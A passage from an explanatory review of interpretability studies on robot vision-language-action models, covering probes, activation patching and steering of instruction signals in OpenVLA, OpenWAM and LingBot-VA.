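| No | Any | 4.2% |

They interpret the last row as failures to understand the instruction and the middle row as failures to act on that understanding. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the policy's movement responded to the change of instruction in only 7.7% of cases, so in most of the others the arm must have been heading roughly that way already. The sorting also relies on what Qwen2.5-VL understood, which may differ from what OpenVLA understood.

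For that reason the researchers also probed OpenVLA. With the position descriptions, a linear probe on its activations identified the change of target in all 180 test pairs. The figure was 59.4% for a probe on activations from the instruction alone and 65.6% for one with the wrong images. OpenVLA had therefore combined the words with the image, which is better evidence of a situation model than a probe result that might only reflect recognition of a name. OpenVLA's movements responded to the change in 9.4% of the same pairs.

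The study also asked OpenVLA a comprehension question, and the model named the new target correctly in only one of 20 cases, probably because its training for robot control had damaged its ability to answer questions. On a test that relies on questions, as ICLWorld does, OpenVLA would have appeared not to register the target at all.

The probe found the information in OpenVLA but did not show that the model uses it, and the same was true of the removed objects in the box experiments. To test this, Jin and colleagues copied activations at one layer from the run with the new instruction into the run with the old one. The movement responded in 8% of cases before the change and 7% after it. Copying activations at a single layer may not be enough to redirect the arm, so this result does not rule out that OpenVLA uses the information.

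Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a probe can mislead on this point. They trained one to read how much of a task remained, and on ordinary episodes it reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When they changed the fruit named in the instruction, its readings stayed almost the same, although the arm was no longer making progress on the instructed task. A retrained probe did respond to the new name, but its R² on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33. They call a property weakly decodable if a probe can read it under ordinary conditions, strongly decodable if the probe also gives the right reading after a relevant change in the input, and steerable if editing the property in the activations changes the action accordingly. Progress was not steerable in their test, though they tried only one direction at one layer.

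### Strengthening the instruction

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, the correlation between probe scores and success could not show whether the decoded information influenced the robot, so the study also changed the activations.

Its explanation is that two signals compete. Suppose training has left the model with a preference for object B, and compare the activations for the parts of the image that show A and B:

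| | Instruction: take A | Instruction: take B |
|---|---|---|
| Part showing A | a + I | a |
| Part showing B | b + P | b + P + I |

The letters a and b stand for the objects' appearance, P for the learned preference and I for a mark that the instruction attaches to its target. Subtracting the second row from the first gives a − b − P + I for "take A" and a − b − P − I for "take B". Half the difference between these results is I.

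In the model OpenWAM, the researchers multiplied I by 32 and added the result to the part of the image that showed the instructed object, which raised success on picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting the preference from the usual object to the instructed one raised success to 50.8%. Without these changes, the size of I in one layer was about 3.4, and the size of the component that contains the preference was 26.1. That component also includes the difference in appearance between the objects, so the preference itself may be smaller than 26.1.

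The experiment shows that the mark can direct the arm if it is strong enough. But the researchers chose where in the image to add it, so they partly pointed out the object for the model. Their second method avoids this by adding classifiers during training that had to predict from the activations which part of the image an instruction referred to. The training included new instructions for familiar scenes but no demonstrations of the movements they required. The researchers removed the classifiers before the test, and OpenWAM's success on a broader set of tasks rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The mark grew to 14.1 and pointed in almost the same direction as before, which suggests that training mainly strengthened something the model already had.

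In a test on a real robot, the table held a red, a green and a blue button, but the training data only showed the red one being pressed. OpenWAM never pressed the green or blue button when told to. After the extra training, it did so in all ten trials. The method worked less well for LingBot-VA, another of the models, which often failed even after reaching the right object. In picking tasks with a two-armed robot, the extra training raised the share of trials in which LingBot-VA reached the right object from 10.0% to 88.4%, but it completed the task in only 34.8% of trials.
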